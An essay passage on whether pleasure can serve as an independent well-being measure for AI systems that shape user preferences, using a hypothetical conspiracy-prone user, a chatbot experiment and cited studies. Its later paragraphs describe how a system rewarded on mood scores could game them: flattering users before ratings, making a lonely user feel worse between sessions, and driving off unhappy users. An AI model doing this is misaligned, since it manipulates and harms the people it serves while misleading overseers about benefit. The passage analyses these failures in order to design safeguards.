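As a system gains more influence over preferences, satisfying them becomes weaker evidence of benefit. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) concludes that designers then need stronger independent measures of well-being, and that users need ways to challenge and reverse what the system does. Ruan's list covers emotions, health, relationships, finances and the state of the planet, and Ruan treats no single indicator as well-being itself. Pleasure is one obvious candidate for an independent measure of well-being.

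Counting pleasure as well as preferences would help in some versions of Bob's case. Suppose believing in conspiracies makes him so anxious that he loses 150 units of pleasure at every step after the first. Each later showing still scores +100 by his new preferences, but the combined score is −50, so influencing him is never the better choice. Counting pleasure could also help him lose a preference that had become locked in. If he was already an anxious conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the combined score would be higher if the system left him alone and let him recover.

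If Bob instead finds conspiracies thrilling and gains 50 units of pleasure at each later step, including pleasure in the measure makes the problem worse. The total after two steps would be +50, compared with zero when counting preferences alone, so influencing him would produce a net gain sooner.

The chatbot experiment falls between these cases. People still enjoyed the warm versions slightly more at the end of the month, so a measure of pleasure would not have counted against them, though it would have shown that most of their early advantage disappeared. A company that compared the chatbots after one conversation would choose a warm one with some confidence, but if it waited a month, it would see a much smaller benefit and no improvement in health.

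A system rewarded for pleasure could also raise the score without making anyone's life more pleasant. The simplest way would be to target the moment of measurement, for example by flattering people just before they rate their mood. Over time, a system might also change how people use the scale, so that they give the same feeling a higher number.

A system scored on how much each session improves a user's mood could also raise its score by making the user feel worse between sessions. Suppose a lonely man's mood is usually 4 out of 10 before he talks to a companion app and 6 afterwards. If the app makes him miss it when he's away, his mood might be 2 before a session and 5 afterwards. The app's score rises from 2 to 3, although he feels worse both before and after.

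A system might also drive away people who are hard to please. If eight users have a mood of 7 and two have a mood of 2, the average is 6. If the two unhappy users leave, the average rises to 7 without anyone feeling better. Training on the score could favour any behaviour that happens to raise it, even if the system has no plan to deceive.

Better measurement would prevent some of these tricks. Researchers could contact users at random times of day, including those who had stopped using the product, and compare them with people randomly assigned to do without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose another safeguard, in which an app that suggests outings would do so only if the benefit was likely enough to outweigh the burden of the journey, and would otherwise leave people to choose for themselves. They tested this only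 in a simulation. Their method also takes each traveller's tastes as given, so an app that could make people enjoy long drives would pass the test more often.

The extra pleasure would be real, so that last problem is not a measurement error. A designer who objected would need other grounds, such as what users had agreed to or a limit on how far the system could change them.

The measure also has to stay independent of the system. A yearly survey of users' moods could help a company decide whether to withdraw a chatbot, as long as nobody had trained the chatbot to improve the results. If the company then used the survey to train the next version, it would need a different way to check whether that version was good for people.
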